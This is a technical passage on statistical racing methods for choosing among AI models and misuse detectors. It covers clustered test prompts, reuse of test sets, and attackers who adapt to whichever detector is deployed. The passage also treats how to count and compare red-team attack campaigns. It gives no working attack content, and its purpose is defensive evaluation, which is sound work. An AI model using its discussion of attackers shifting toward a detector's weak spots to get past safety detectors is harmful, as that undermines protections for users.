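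A tester can also enter pairs of detectors in the race. Each pair uses the stored results of its two members, so it needs no extra evaluations. But ten detectors form 45 pairs, and a detector has to keep running as long as any pair that contains it survives, so the race saves fewer evaluations. A method that needs fewer evaluations is to race single detectors first and then look for the winner's best partner, testing the dropped detectors on the items they skipped after being dropped. This would not find the pair of B and C, because it considers only pairs that include the winner, A. If the candidates include several types of detector, the tester should at least keep the best of each type until the pairs have been compared.

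## What does the independence assumption do in a race?

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that test items are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This assumption combines four claims, and each one supports a different part of a race.

| Claim | What depends on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Items do not influence one another | Error rates of tests, widths of intervals | Ten items are paraphrases of one question |
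| All items come from one distribution | Dropping a candidate for good after a few items | The easy items come first |
| Requests in use come from that distribution too | Predicting future performance from test scores | The test set is in English, but many users write in Hindi |
| Items do not depend on which candidates the tester tests or chooses | Comparing the candidates fairly | A developer tunes one candidate on the test items |

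### Where each claim enters

The Friedman test assumes that the blocks are independent. If the candidates also don't differ, every ordering of them is equally likely in each block, whatever happened in the others. The variance of a candidate's rank sum over k blocks is then k times the variance of its rank in one block, and the threshold for T relies on this. If the blocks come in groups of ten that always repeat the same ordering, the true variance is ten times as large as the test assumes.

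Hoeffding's bound needs independence at one step of its proof. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be scores between 0 and 1 with true average μ. For any positive number λ,

$$E\left[e^{\lambda\sum_i (X_i-\mu)}\right] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} E\left[e^{\lambda (X_i-\mu)}\right] \le e^{n\lambda^2/8}$$

The equality holds because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. The inequality holds because the range from 0 to 1 limits how much a score can vary. The observed average therefore exceeds μ by ε or more with probability at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\varepsilon}$. This bound is lowest when λ is 4ε, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Doubling it to cover errors in both directions and setting the result equal to δ gives the interval used in Hoeffding races.

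The proof also works if the scores are independent but come from different distributions. The interval is then for the average of their expected values. But a race that drops a candidate after 50 items never runs it on the rest, so those 50 items have to represent the others.

No statistical test in a race can check whether the requests a model receives in use resemble the test items. Birattari and colleagues assume that they do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that without an assumption linking test items to requests in use, even a perfect test record puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because a kind of request that almost never appears in the test set could make up nearly all the requests in use.

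Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks.

When the items clearly don't come from one distribution, Birattari and colleagues suggest using any prior knowledge to sort them into homogeneous classes and finding the best candidate for each class. Items that follow the same pattern over time can form a class. A service could, for example, run one race on weekday requests and another on weekend requests. This divides the budget between several races, and the service must be able to recognize a request's class before answering it. The 2002 experiment used only randomly generated maps, so it did not test this suggestion.

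### Paraphrases and templates

Test sets often contain groups of related items, or *clusters*. An author may write a template such as "How do I make X at home?" and fill in ten substances, or paraphrase one request ten times. A candidate that passes one item in a cluster will probably pass the others, so each additional item adds less information.

The *design effect* measures this loss. Suppose that each cluster has m items, that each item's score difference between two candidates has variance σ², and that any two differences in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of the differences in one cluster has variance

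$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The first term is the variance for independent items, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within the cluster. The design effect is the factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of items by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

With clusters of ten prompts and a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 182 independent ones. A test that assumes independence underestimates the standard error by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.35. It therefore declares two candidates different when their scores are only 0.84 true standard errors apart, instead of 1.96. If the candidates are equally good, this happens about 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Weaker correlations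 also matter. Kaur calculates that clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4.

The order of the items affects how early a race can wrongly drop a model. Suppose A and B are equally good overall, but A does better on half of the templates and B on the other half. If the race begins with ten items from a template on which A always wins, and applies a sign test after every item, it drops B after the sixth, when all six of A's wins have come from one template.

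Shuffling the items reduces the dependence among those used in the early rounds. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the first 100 in cluster order come from ten complete clusters and are equivalent to about 18 independent items. In random order, each of the first 100 shares its cluster with an average of only 0.9 of the others, so the design effect is 1.45 and the 100 prompts are equivalent to about 69 independent items. The full test set is equivalent to 182 in either order.

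Clusters also make passing every prompt weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose 300 prompts form 30 clusters of ten, and a candidate always passes or fails a whole cluster. If it fails 1% of the time, it has a 74% chance of passing all 300, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent. When results within a cluster are correlated but not identical, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from cluster to cluster, because putting the effective sample size into the usual formula is only an approximation.

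### How large the effect is in practice

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect for Anthropic models on three sets of grouped questions. The last column is the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio.

| Test set | What forms a cluster | Questions | Clusters | True standard error compared with the naive one | Effective sample size |
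|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | About 1,030 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | About 710 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | About 2,900 |

Question sets generated from templates can lose far more information. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 expert rules about maintaining industrial machines into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, which they estimate carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. The top three language models scored within a point of each other, and tests that accounted for the rules could not separate them.

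In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped the attack prompts in four test sets by similarity of meaning. They conclude that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their count is strict because it treats each cluster as one sample, even if its prompts sometimes give different results.

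Repeated runs on one item also form a cluster. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined language models that rated the same answer ten times. Treating the ten ratings as independent typically understated the standard error by a factor of 2.7, so the ten together gave only as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, no number of repetitions would have given more information than two independent ratings.

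When a person attacks a model by adapting each prompt to the last answer, the prompts influence one another, so Kaur counts a campaign of 100 such prompts as one trial. A second trial needs a different attacker or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

### What blocking removes and what it leaves

A race compares candidates on the same items, which removes part of the problem that dependence causes. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt were similar, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information about the overall rate as 407 independent answers would. The shared prompts still made comparisons between the models more precise, because each prompt acted as a block.

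A model of the scores explains why. Zouhar and colleagues described each score as the system's quality plus the item's difficulty plus random error. Clusters add another term. For candidate j on item i in cluster c,

$$s_{ji} = q_j + d_i + a_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

where $a_{jc}$ is how much better or worse candidate j does on that cluster than its overall quality and the items' difficulty would predict. Subtracting B's score from A's removes $d_i$, even if difficulty is very similar within each cluster. The difference $a_{Ac} - a_{Bc}$ remains, and it is the same for every item in the cluster. The correlation that matters in a race is therefore

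$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(a_{Ac}-a_{Bc})}{\text{Var}(a_{Ac}-a_{Bc}) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon_{Ai}-\varepsilon_{Bi})}$$

A comparison of two candidates loses no evidence when ten paraphrases of a question are hard for both, but when all ten favour A, they count as little more than one piece of evidence for A. Miller's ratios describe the scores of single models, so they probably overstate the evidence lost in a race.

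Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured what remains after blocking. The data were the scores of ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and the clusters were the subjects. For the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, the median correlation was only 0.001. But the clusters average 859 questions, so even that correlation nearly doubles the number of questions needed. Three of the pairs show how much the effect varies:

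| Places in the ranking | Gap in percentage points | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 778 | 778 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 6.74 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

The number of questions needed is the number that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. With the correction, even the full test set is too small to confirm the largest gap here, because most of it comes from particular subjects. Yet this pair looks the easiest to separate, and a race would probably drop the weaker model after a few hundred questions.

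Whether the tester needs the correction depends on how the winning model will be used. If users will ask about exactly these 14 subjects in known proportions, the tester can fix each subject's share of the items and doesn't need the correction. If the subjects stand for many others, the correction is appropriate, because the tester has a sample of only 14 subjects, and more questions about those 14 add little information about the rest.

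The way the tester forms the clusters also matters. In Kotawala's analysis, the test set was too small for four of the nine pairs when the questions were treated as independent, six when they were clustered by subject, five when each subject was split in half, and all nine when they were clustered by difficulty. The tester should therefore define the clusters before the race, based on how the questions were made.

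### Whole clusters as blocks

The fix is to treat each cluster as one block. The tester draws a cluster at random, runs every surviving candidate on its items, and averages each candidate's scores. The race then uses the ranks of these averages or the differences between them, and k is the number of clusters, not the number of items. The tester can eliminate candidates only at the end of a cluster.

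With 100 clusters of ten items, averaging each cluster gives the race 100 blocks instead of 1,000. At a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, each average has 55% of the variance of a single item, so the 100 averages are as precise as 182 independent items. Averaging loses no real information and avoids the inflated error rate that comes from treating all 1,000 items as independent.

Running every item in a cluster is often a poor use of the budget. One item from each of the 100 clusters gives 100 independent results for 100 evaluations per candidate. Two items from each take 200 evaluations but give only as much information as 133 independent results, and all ten take 1,000 evaluations for the equivalent of 182. If more clusters are available, the tester should draw them and use only one or two items from each.

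When F-Race ranks models on cluster averages to correct for dependence between items, the model with the best overall rank may have a worse average score than a rival. This can happen because cluster averages can take many values, even when single items are pass/fail.

If clusters differ in size, the tester has to decide whether each cluster or each item should count equally, and this choice can change which model wins. On one of Llewellyn and colleagues' test sets, two models had average rates of 31% and 21% when every prompt counted equally. When every cluster counted equally, the rates were 26% and 24% with automatically formed clusters, and 20% and 23% with clusters based on human labels. The right weights depend on how common each kind of request is in actual use.

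To weight items equally, the tester can use a formula that Miller gives for the standard error of the average difference:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i-\bar{D})\right)^2}$$

Here $D_i$ is the score difference on item i and $\bar{D}$ is its average over all n items. The formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. It is reliable only with at least a few dozen clusters.

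### Using one test set for many races

Good test items are expensive, so developers often use the same ones for many races. If all the candidates existed before the first race, reusing items only adds more opportunities for error. In the earlier example with ten candidates and 500 items, keeping the overall risk at 5% across 20 such races widens the Hoeffding intervals from ±0.110 to ±0.123.

The problem is much worse when the results of one race influence the candidates in the next. Suppose 100 candidates answer 500 yes/no questions by guessing at random. The developer keeps the 50 or so that get more than half right and builds a new candidate that answers by their majority vote. The new candidate will get about 60% of those questions right, but 50% of new ones. In the next race on the same questions, it will usually beat a candidate whose true accuracy is 55%. This happens to some degree,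 even unintentionally, whenever a developer studies the failures in one race and enters a corrected version in the next, or when a program searches for better prompts on the same items.

Telling developers only which candidate won limits what they can learn about the items, but the remaining guarantee is weak. With ten candidates in each race, 20 races have 10²⁰ possible sequences of winners, and each sequence could lead to different candidates. Allowing for every sequence widens a 95% Hoeffding interval for one score on 500 items from ±0.06 to ±0.22.

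Anytime-valid tests don't solve the problem either. Kotawala recommends them for public leaderboards, where new models keep arriving, and finds that they roughly double the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro. They protect a tester who keeps adding new items and stops at a favourable moment, but they don't help if the candidates adapt to a fixed set of items. The tester therefore has to replace items regularly and reserve some that no developer has seen, to be used in a single test at the end.

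### Starting with the easy items

Races normally draw items at random. Styles and Hoos (2013), in *Ordered Racing Protocols for Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, order them from easiest to hardest instead. They were tuning programs for problems that can take hours to solve, and measured a problem's difficulty by how long the program took to solve it with its default settings. Only the surviving candidates run on the last items, so leaving the slowest problems until the end reduces the total computing time.

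They compared the two orders on one program, a solver for the travelling salesman problem. With a budget of 100 processor-days, their own race found settings that made the solver 2.29 times as fast as the default when the items were in order, and 2.11 times as fast when the order was random. For F-Race, the figures were 2.11 and 2.10. Ordering the items gave better results at all three budgets they tried, but the gains were modest.

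A race that runs easy items first may drop a candidate that is weak on those items but strong on hard ones. Suppose B scores 4 points lower than A on the easy half of the items and 10 points higher on the hard half. B is 3 points better overall, but the race may drop it before the hard items begin. Styles and Hoos saw a similar pattern in the travelling salesman solver, where good results on easy problems tended to go with poor results on hard ones. They therefore raced on problems of intermediate difficulty and left out the easiest.

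Running easy items first saves little when every item takes about the same time to run, as with short prompts. Zouhar and colleagues gained from nearly the opposite order, starting with translations that were hard relative to the time needed to judge them. Easy items are more useful at the start of a race between agents, where one task may take a minute and another several hours. The tester should then check that the dropped candidates are also worse on a few long tasks.

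### Which guarantees need less than independence

Some of the proofs work under a weaker requirement, the *martingale condition*. For the score differences between two candidates with a true gap of Δ, it states that

$$E[D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}] = \Delta$$

The condition means that the expected difference between two candidates on the next item equals their true gap, whatever has happened so far. Earlier results may affect how hard the next item is or how much the scores vary, but not the expected difference. If the tester switches to longer prompts whenever several candidates fail in a row, the items are no longer independent, but the condition still holds if the expected gap is the same on long and short prompts.

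Hoeffding's proof needs only a small change. Instead of splitting the expected value into a product all at once, it deals with the items one at a time, starting from the last. Given the earlier scores, each item still contributes a factor of at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, so the bound is the same. Other methods differ in what they need:

| Method | Does its guarantee survive? |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding race | Yes, if each candidate's expected score stays the same whatever came before |
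| Error bounds for Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving | Yes, on the same condition, because their proofs use Hoeffding's bound |
| Betting on decisive items | Yes, if an inferior or equal candidate never has more than an even chance of winning the next one |
| Sign test at a planned number of decisive items | Yes, if equal candidates always have an even chance of winning the next one |
| Friedman test | Only the joint test, and only if every ordering of the candidates remains equally likely whatever came before |
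| Paired t-test | Approximately, with many items and a stable variance |

F-Race's comparisons with the leader gain no guarantee from the martingale condition. They don't have one even when the items are independent.

Consecutive paraphrases of the same item violate the condition, because a win on one makes a win on the next more likely. Drawing whole clusters of paraphrases at random, and treating each cluster as a single block, restores it. Sorting items by difficulty also violates the condition if the gap between the candidates depends on difficulty. Including items that a developer has already used to improve one of the candidates violates it too.

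When the expected gap changes during the race, a Hoeffding interval around the average difference still contains, with the stated probability, the average of the expected gaps at the times the items ran. The tester can conclude that one candidate was better on the kinds of items in the race. That conclusion may not hold for next month's requests if attackers have adapted to the chosen candidate or the mix of ordinary requests has changed.

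## What happens when attackers adapt?

Attackers can mislead a race without knowing that it exists. If the early attacks differ from the later ones, the race may drop a detector that is weak only against the early ones. Theorists model this case with an *oblivious adversary*, an imagined opponent who fixes every candidate's score on every item before testing begins, in any pattern. An *adaptive adversary* responds to the tester's choices, for example by looking for attacks that the deployed detector misses. Testing at random throughout protects a race against an oblivious adversary. An adaptive adversary is harder to handle because choosing a detector changes the attacks it will face.

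### When the early attacks mislead

Suppose two misuse detectors with the same false positive rate face 500 attacks in the order in which they arrived:

| Detector | First 100 attacks caught | Next 400 caught | All 500 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 66% |

After 100 attacks, B leads by 20 points. If the detectors' errors are independent, B has caught about 27 attacks that A missed, and A has caught about 7 that B missed, so T is 400/34 = 11.8, far above the threshold of 3.84. The race drops A, although A is the better detector by 20 points overall. If the tester had kept both, A would have taken the lead at about the 167th attack.

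A more cautious test makes this mistake less often but doesn't rule it out. The Hoeffding race from the earlier example, which needs a 27-point lead after 100 items, would keep A here. But if the first phase lasted 200 attacks, the required lead would fall to 19 points and the race would drop A, even though A would still be better overall, 82% to 72%.

If the tester already has all 500 attacks, shuffling them solves the problem, because about 80 of the first 100 would then come from the later phase. A tester who runs the race on attacks as they arrive can't do this, because future attacks aren't available to shuffle.

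### Testing at random

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues first presented their analysis of this problem at a conference in July 2018. Their 2026 revision corrects the proof of the main theorem and adds computer-checked proofs. In their setting, the tester has n evaluations and K candidates. For each item, the tester runs one candidate and sees only its score. The best candidate is the one with the highest total score over all n items, including scores the tester did not see.

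An adversary can easily fool a tester who drops candidates with poor early scores. Testing in a fixed order is also unsafe, because the adversary can put uninformative scores on the items that each candidate will get. The tester therefore has to pick candidates at random, giving each one some chance of being run on each item.

The simplest method gives every candidate the same chance of being tested each time. Its error falls exponentially with n/H_UNIF, where H_UNIF is the difficulty measure for equal testing introduced earlier. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no method can do much better against the worst sequence, though this result is loose because the constants in the two exponents differ by a factor of about 300. The proof also requires at least 4,096 candidates, which they think is probably a technical artifact.

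Testing is easier when the tester can save and replay attacks, because several candidates can then run on the same attack. In the example, the tester could select a random fifth of the attacks as they arrive and run both detectors on them. That would give about 100 blocks spread over the whole period, for 200 evaluations, and A would be about 20 points ahead. The tester could also bring back a dropped candidate and test it on a random sample of the attacks that arrived after it was dropped. The theory matters most when each attack can be used to test only one detector, as in live use, where the attacker's next message depends on the last answer.

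### Why no method is best in both worlds

Equal testing wastes evaluations when the scores are independent draws from fixed distributions. Ideally, one method would do as well as the elimination schedules on such scores and as well as equal testing against an adversary, without the tester knowing which case applies. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, came close to this for a different goal, earning the highest total score during the test. According to *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019), their method mostly treats the scores as independent but keeps sampling the apparently bad candidates in case an adversary is hiding how good they are.

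Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no method for picking one best candidate at the end achieves the best rates in both cases. They construct two situations that the tester can hardly tell apart but that have different right answers. Suppose the tester has 1,600 evaluations for 32 candidates. The leader passes 50% of items, the runner-up 48%, and the others progressively fewer, down to 42% for the last.

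In the first 800 evaluations, at least one of the 17 candidates ranked from 16th to 32nd gets no more than 47 tests on average. Call it Z, and suppose it is the last-ranked candidate. Now compare two situations:

- In the steady one, Z actually passes 50.5% of items from beginning to end, so Z is the best candidate.
- In the changing one, Z passes 42% in the first half and 50.5% in the second. Its overall rate is 46.25%, so the original leader is the best.

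The two situations differ only in Z's scores in the first half. With 47 tests, the tester expects about 24 passes in the steady situation and 20 in the changing one, and chance alone often produces a difference of four. A tester who almost always names Z in the steady situation will therefore name Z too often in the changing one.

A larger budget makes the two situations easier to distinguish, but only at a limited rate. Write $\Delta_{(k)}$ for the gap of the candidate ranked k-th, as before. If Z is ranked about i-th, the first phase has to last for roughly $2n\Delta_{(1)}/\Delta_{(i)}$ evaluations to keep Z's total below the leader's. Z gets at most about 2/i of these, and the evidence from each test is proportional to $\Delta_{(i)}^2$. The total evidence is therefore proportional to $n\Delta_{(1)}\Delta_{(i)}/i$. Choosing the rank that makes this smallest gives n divided by a new measure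 of difficulty,

$$H_{\text{BOB}} = \frac{1}{\Delta_{(1)}}\max_k \frac{k}{\Delta_{(k)}}$$

where BOB stands for "best of both worlds". It always lies between H_SR, the measure for elimination schedules, and H_UNIF. The price of robustness depends on the pattern of gaps:

| Candidates | H_SR | H_BOB | H_UNIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, with one rival 2 points behind and 14 rivals 20 points behind | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
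| 16, with all rivals 2 points behind | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 20, with one rival 2 points behind and 18 rivals 13 points behind | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
| 32, with gaps growing from 2 to 8 points as the square root of rank | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Robustness carries no penalty by this measure in the first two rows. In the last row, H_BOB is four times H_SR, because many candidates are too good to rule out quickly and there are too many of them to test thoroughly at the start.

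These ratios show how the difficulty grows, not how many extra evaluations a tester will need. The theorem contains a constant of 2,048, so by a rough calculation it proves a conflict only when there are millions of candidates. With 32 candidates, it does not rule out a method that does well in both situations.

### A method that never drops anyone

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a method, P1, that comes close to the limit. Before each evaluation, P1 ranks the candidates by their estimated totals and picks one with probability proportional to 1/rank, a rule that Zouhar and colleagues later used for translation systems. With 32 candidates, the lowest-ranked one still gets 0.8% of the tests, about a quarter of its share under equal testing. The tester doesn't need to know the budget in advance to use P1.

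When the share of attacks each detector receives changes over time, one detector can look better only because it ran on easier items, as with the translation systems. Suppose there are 500 early attacks and 500 later ones. Detector A would catch 90% of the early attacks and 50% of the later ones, while B would catch 85% and 45%. The tester gives A 10% of the early attacks and 90% of the later ones, and B gets the rest. A then catches 270 of its 500 attacks, or 54%, and B catches 405 of its 500, or 81%.

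P1 corrects for this by dividing each score by the probability of picking that detector at that moment. A's 45 early catches count as 45/0.1 = 450 and its 225 later ones as 225/0.9 = 250, for a total of 700 out of 1,000. The same calculation gives B 650, so A leads by the correct five percentage points. The estimates are right on average but can be noisy, since a single catch by a detector with a 1% chance of being picked counts as 100.

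P1's guarantee against an oblivious adversary is weaker than equal testing's by a factor that grows like log K. On independent scores, its difficulty is at most H_BOB times the square of a factor that also grows like log K. As before, the proven bounds are too loose for planning. In the example with 32 candidates, the bound on the error for independent scores falls to 5% only after about three billion evaluations.

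Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested P1 only on independent scores. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023) give some evidence about scores that change over time in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity*. They simulated web page layouts whose click rates rose and fell periodically. Two methods designed for stable scores had error rates that ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on the size and period of the swings. Methods that kept some random testing of all the layouts had much steadier error rates. However, when random tests were added to an existing elimination method in the simplest way, the method lost its advantage on a stable problem and did about as well as random testing alone.

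The layouts in these experiments shared components, so a click on one layout was also evidence about others. Prompts or fine-tunes assembled from the same settings may have a similar structure. If the score is a sum of effects of d features, the worst-case difficulty is $d/\Delta_{(1)}^2$ instead of $K/\Delta_{(1)}^2$, which is much smaller when a few features generate thousands of combinations. Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) refine this result in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, proving that the tester needs accurate comparisons only between candidates that could finish first and second under some pattern of effects.

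All these guarantees concern past items. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the best candidate for the next item, because an adversary can choose any scores for that item. P1 can find the detector that did best on the last 500 attacks, which is enough to review past performance. Deploying that detector also requires assuming that the next attacks will resemble the last ones.

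### When attackers respond to the chosen detector

Now suppose there are two types of attack, x and y. A catches 95% of x and 40% of y, while B catches 80% and 75%. On a test set with 90% x and 10% y, A catches 89.5% and B catches 79.5%, so the tester deploys A. Attackers discover that most y attacks get through and switch to them. A now catches 40% of attacks, while B would have caught 75%.

The race made no statistical error, and more items of the same kind would only have made the tester more confident in A. A is better as long as x makes up more than 70% of attacks, but deploying A gives attackers a reason to change that share. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes such gaming as a well-known obstacle to using machine learning in practice.

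Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general framework for models that change the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts attacks on a model as one case of this. Write D(θ) for the distribution of items that arrive when candidate θ is in use, and s(θ, i) for its score on item i. The quantity that matters after deployment is

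$$V(\theta) = E_{i\sim D(\theta)}\,[s(\theta,i)]$$

A race estimates a different quantity, because all its items come from a single test distribution. In the example, V is 40% for A and 75% for B, since type y is also the slightly more successful attack against B.

A candidate is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the items that result from its own use. Detector A is unstable because B does better on the attacks that A attracts, so a tester who deployed A, collected new attacks and raced the detectors again would switch to B. B is stable, so the tester would have no reason to switch back.

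### Replaying old attacks

Repeating the race on recent attacks doesn't always produce a good choice. Suppose three other detectors, P, Q and R, face attacks of types u and v. P catches 40% of u and 95% of v, Q catches 95% of u and 40% of v, and R catches 70% of both. Attackers use whichever type works better, or split evenly if both work equally well.

| Detector in use | Attacks that arrive | P catches | Q catches | R catches |
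|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | All u | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Q | All v | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| R | Half u, half v | 67.5% | 67.5% | 70% |

After P has been in use for a month, Q wins a race on that month's attacks. A month later, P wins again. R never wins, although it is the only stable detector and would catch 70% of attacks once attackers had adapted, compared with 40% for P or Q. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such a sequence of updates a cat-and-mouse game, which ends when the developer reaches a stable model.

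Keeping the old attacks helps in this example. On the two months together, P and Q each catch 67.5% and R catches 70%, so a race on the combined data chooses R. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn continuously. Learning methods reach stability if their average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks towards zero, no matter how the data respond to the model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that earlier conditions for stability assumed a smooth response. Attackers who all switch from u to v at once violate that assumption.

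Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why comparisons on old data become hard to interpret. *Regret* usually means how much worse the tester did than the best single candidate would have done on the same items. But if attackers reacted to P, then Q's 95% on those attacks assumes the impossible, that attackers would have kept responding to P while the tester used Q. Their alternative, *policy regret*, compares P's results with those Q would have had if the tester had used it from the start and attackers had responded to it.

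No method can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose attackers look only at which detector the tester uses first. All later attacks succeed if it is P and fail otherwise, whatever the tester does next. A tester who happens to start with P can't undo the mistake. Ordinary regret would still be zero, because every detector does equally badly on the later attacks.

Arora and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if attackers respond only to recent choices and the tester uses each candidate for a long period before switching. For example, if attackers respond to the detectors used in the past two weeks and each detector runs for ten weeks, the first two weeks of results partly reflect the response to the previous detector, and the other eight show the response to the current one. The drawback is that every attack that gets through during the comparison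 does real harm. For linear detectors, *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) gives a learning method whose policy regret per round shrinks for a broad family of attacker cost functions, even if the developer doesn't know them.

### What attackers can afford

A developer who can't experiment on live attackers has to model their response. Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change an input to get a better result, but each change carries a penalty. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, Contestant makes the change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and the penalty is less than 2. Jury wants a classifier that is accurate after these changes.

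Suppose a detector flags requests that score above 0.7. Attackers can reword a request to lower its score, but rewording makes the answer less useful to them, and a reduction of more than 0.2 isn't worthwhile. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the detector still catches every attack that would originally have scored above 0.7, but it also flags harmless requests between 0.5 and 0.7. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that changing an input causes an error only if the input deserved rejection. Harmless users can therefore reword their requests to get past the stricter detector without causing an error, though many won't know how to.

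Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. They set the costs to reflect the income a spammer would lose, since removing a link, for example, can defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when they simulated only a small amount of gaming and got the costs partly wrong. Mixtures of the two classifiers were often both accurate and resistant to gaming. The responses were simulated, so the results don't show how real spammers would have reacted.

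Keeping the winner of a race secret offers only limited protection, because information can leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who use the data available to them to estimate the unpublished classifier that judges them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that revealing partial information about the classifier can improve its accuracy if this helps qualified people more than unqualified ones. For example, a developer might tell users which kinds of requests the service refuses without publishing the detector's scores.

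By the same idea, an item in a race can be an attacker's aim together with all the versions of the request that the attacker has the resources to try, rather than a single request. A detector passes the item only if it catches every version. If each aim has one version of type x and one of type y, and the results are independent, A catches both in 38% of cases (0.95 × 0.40) and B in 60% (0.80 × 0.75). F-Race can use these scores like any other pass/fail results. Each item takes more evaluations, but the tester can stop running a detector on an item after its first miss.

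### Choosing by the worst case

A simpler approach, *worst-case selection*, is to choose the detector whose lowest catch rate across the attack types is highest. A's lowest rate is 40% and B's is 75%, so the tester chooses B.

If attackers don't adapt, choosing B lowers the catch rate from 89.5% to 79.5%. If they move entirely to type y with probability q, B loses 10 points with probability 1 − q and gains 35 with probability q. B is therefore the better choice if q is above 22%.

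The worst case should also account for how much harm each attack does. Suppose a successful attack of type y does only 30% as much harm as one of type x. Attackers who want to do the most harm would use y against A, for an average harm of 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18 per attempt, and x against B, for an average of 0.20. A is now slightly better, although its lowest catch rate is still 40%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning the patterns in a population and steering its behaviour. Here A reduces harm partly by steering attackers towards less harmful attacks.

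An ordinary race is likely to drop the detector with the best worst-case catch rate. If 90% of attacks are type x and 10% are type y, and errors are independent, a race between A and B would typically drop B after about 100 attacks, only ten of them type y. A race for the worst case needs enough attacks of every type and a different elimination rule. The tester calculates an interval for each detector's catch rate on each type, and drops a detector when the top of its interval for any one type is below the bottom of every one of the leader's intervals. With ordinary 95% intervals, about 30 attacks of each type would be enough to drop A. More types and more candidates require wider intervals.

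With many attack types, the lowest observed rate tends to understate a detector's true worst rate. If a detector catches 80% of each of 20 types, and the tester has 50 attacks of each, its lowest observed rate will average about 69%. All candidates should therefore run on the same types, with the same number of attacks for each. The winner then needs a new test on the type where it did worst. Even so, worst-case selection covers only the types the tester has thought of.

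### Fresh attacks on each finalist

The developer can have experts attack each finalist directly to find weaknesses that are missing from the test set. Every finalist needs its own attacks, because if experts attack only P and the tester replays the successful attacks on Q and R, the results will favour Q and R, as in the table of replayed attacks.

The experts should have the same time, information and access for each finalist, and be free to change their approach in response to its answers. The score can be the share of campaigns that achieve a chosen harmful aim within the time limit. As Kaur argues, a campaign of many related attempts counts as one trial, so this stage is expensive. If experts succeed in 60% of campaigns against one finalist and 25% against another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 27 separate campaigns against each.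 With only ten against each, six successes to three could easily be due to chance.

Having the same experts attack every finalist removes some of the variation in skill, but what they learn from one finalist may help them against the next. The developer can balance this effect across finalists by having different experts attack them in different orders.

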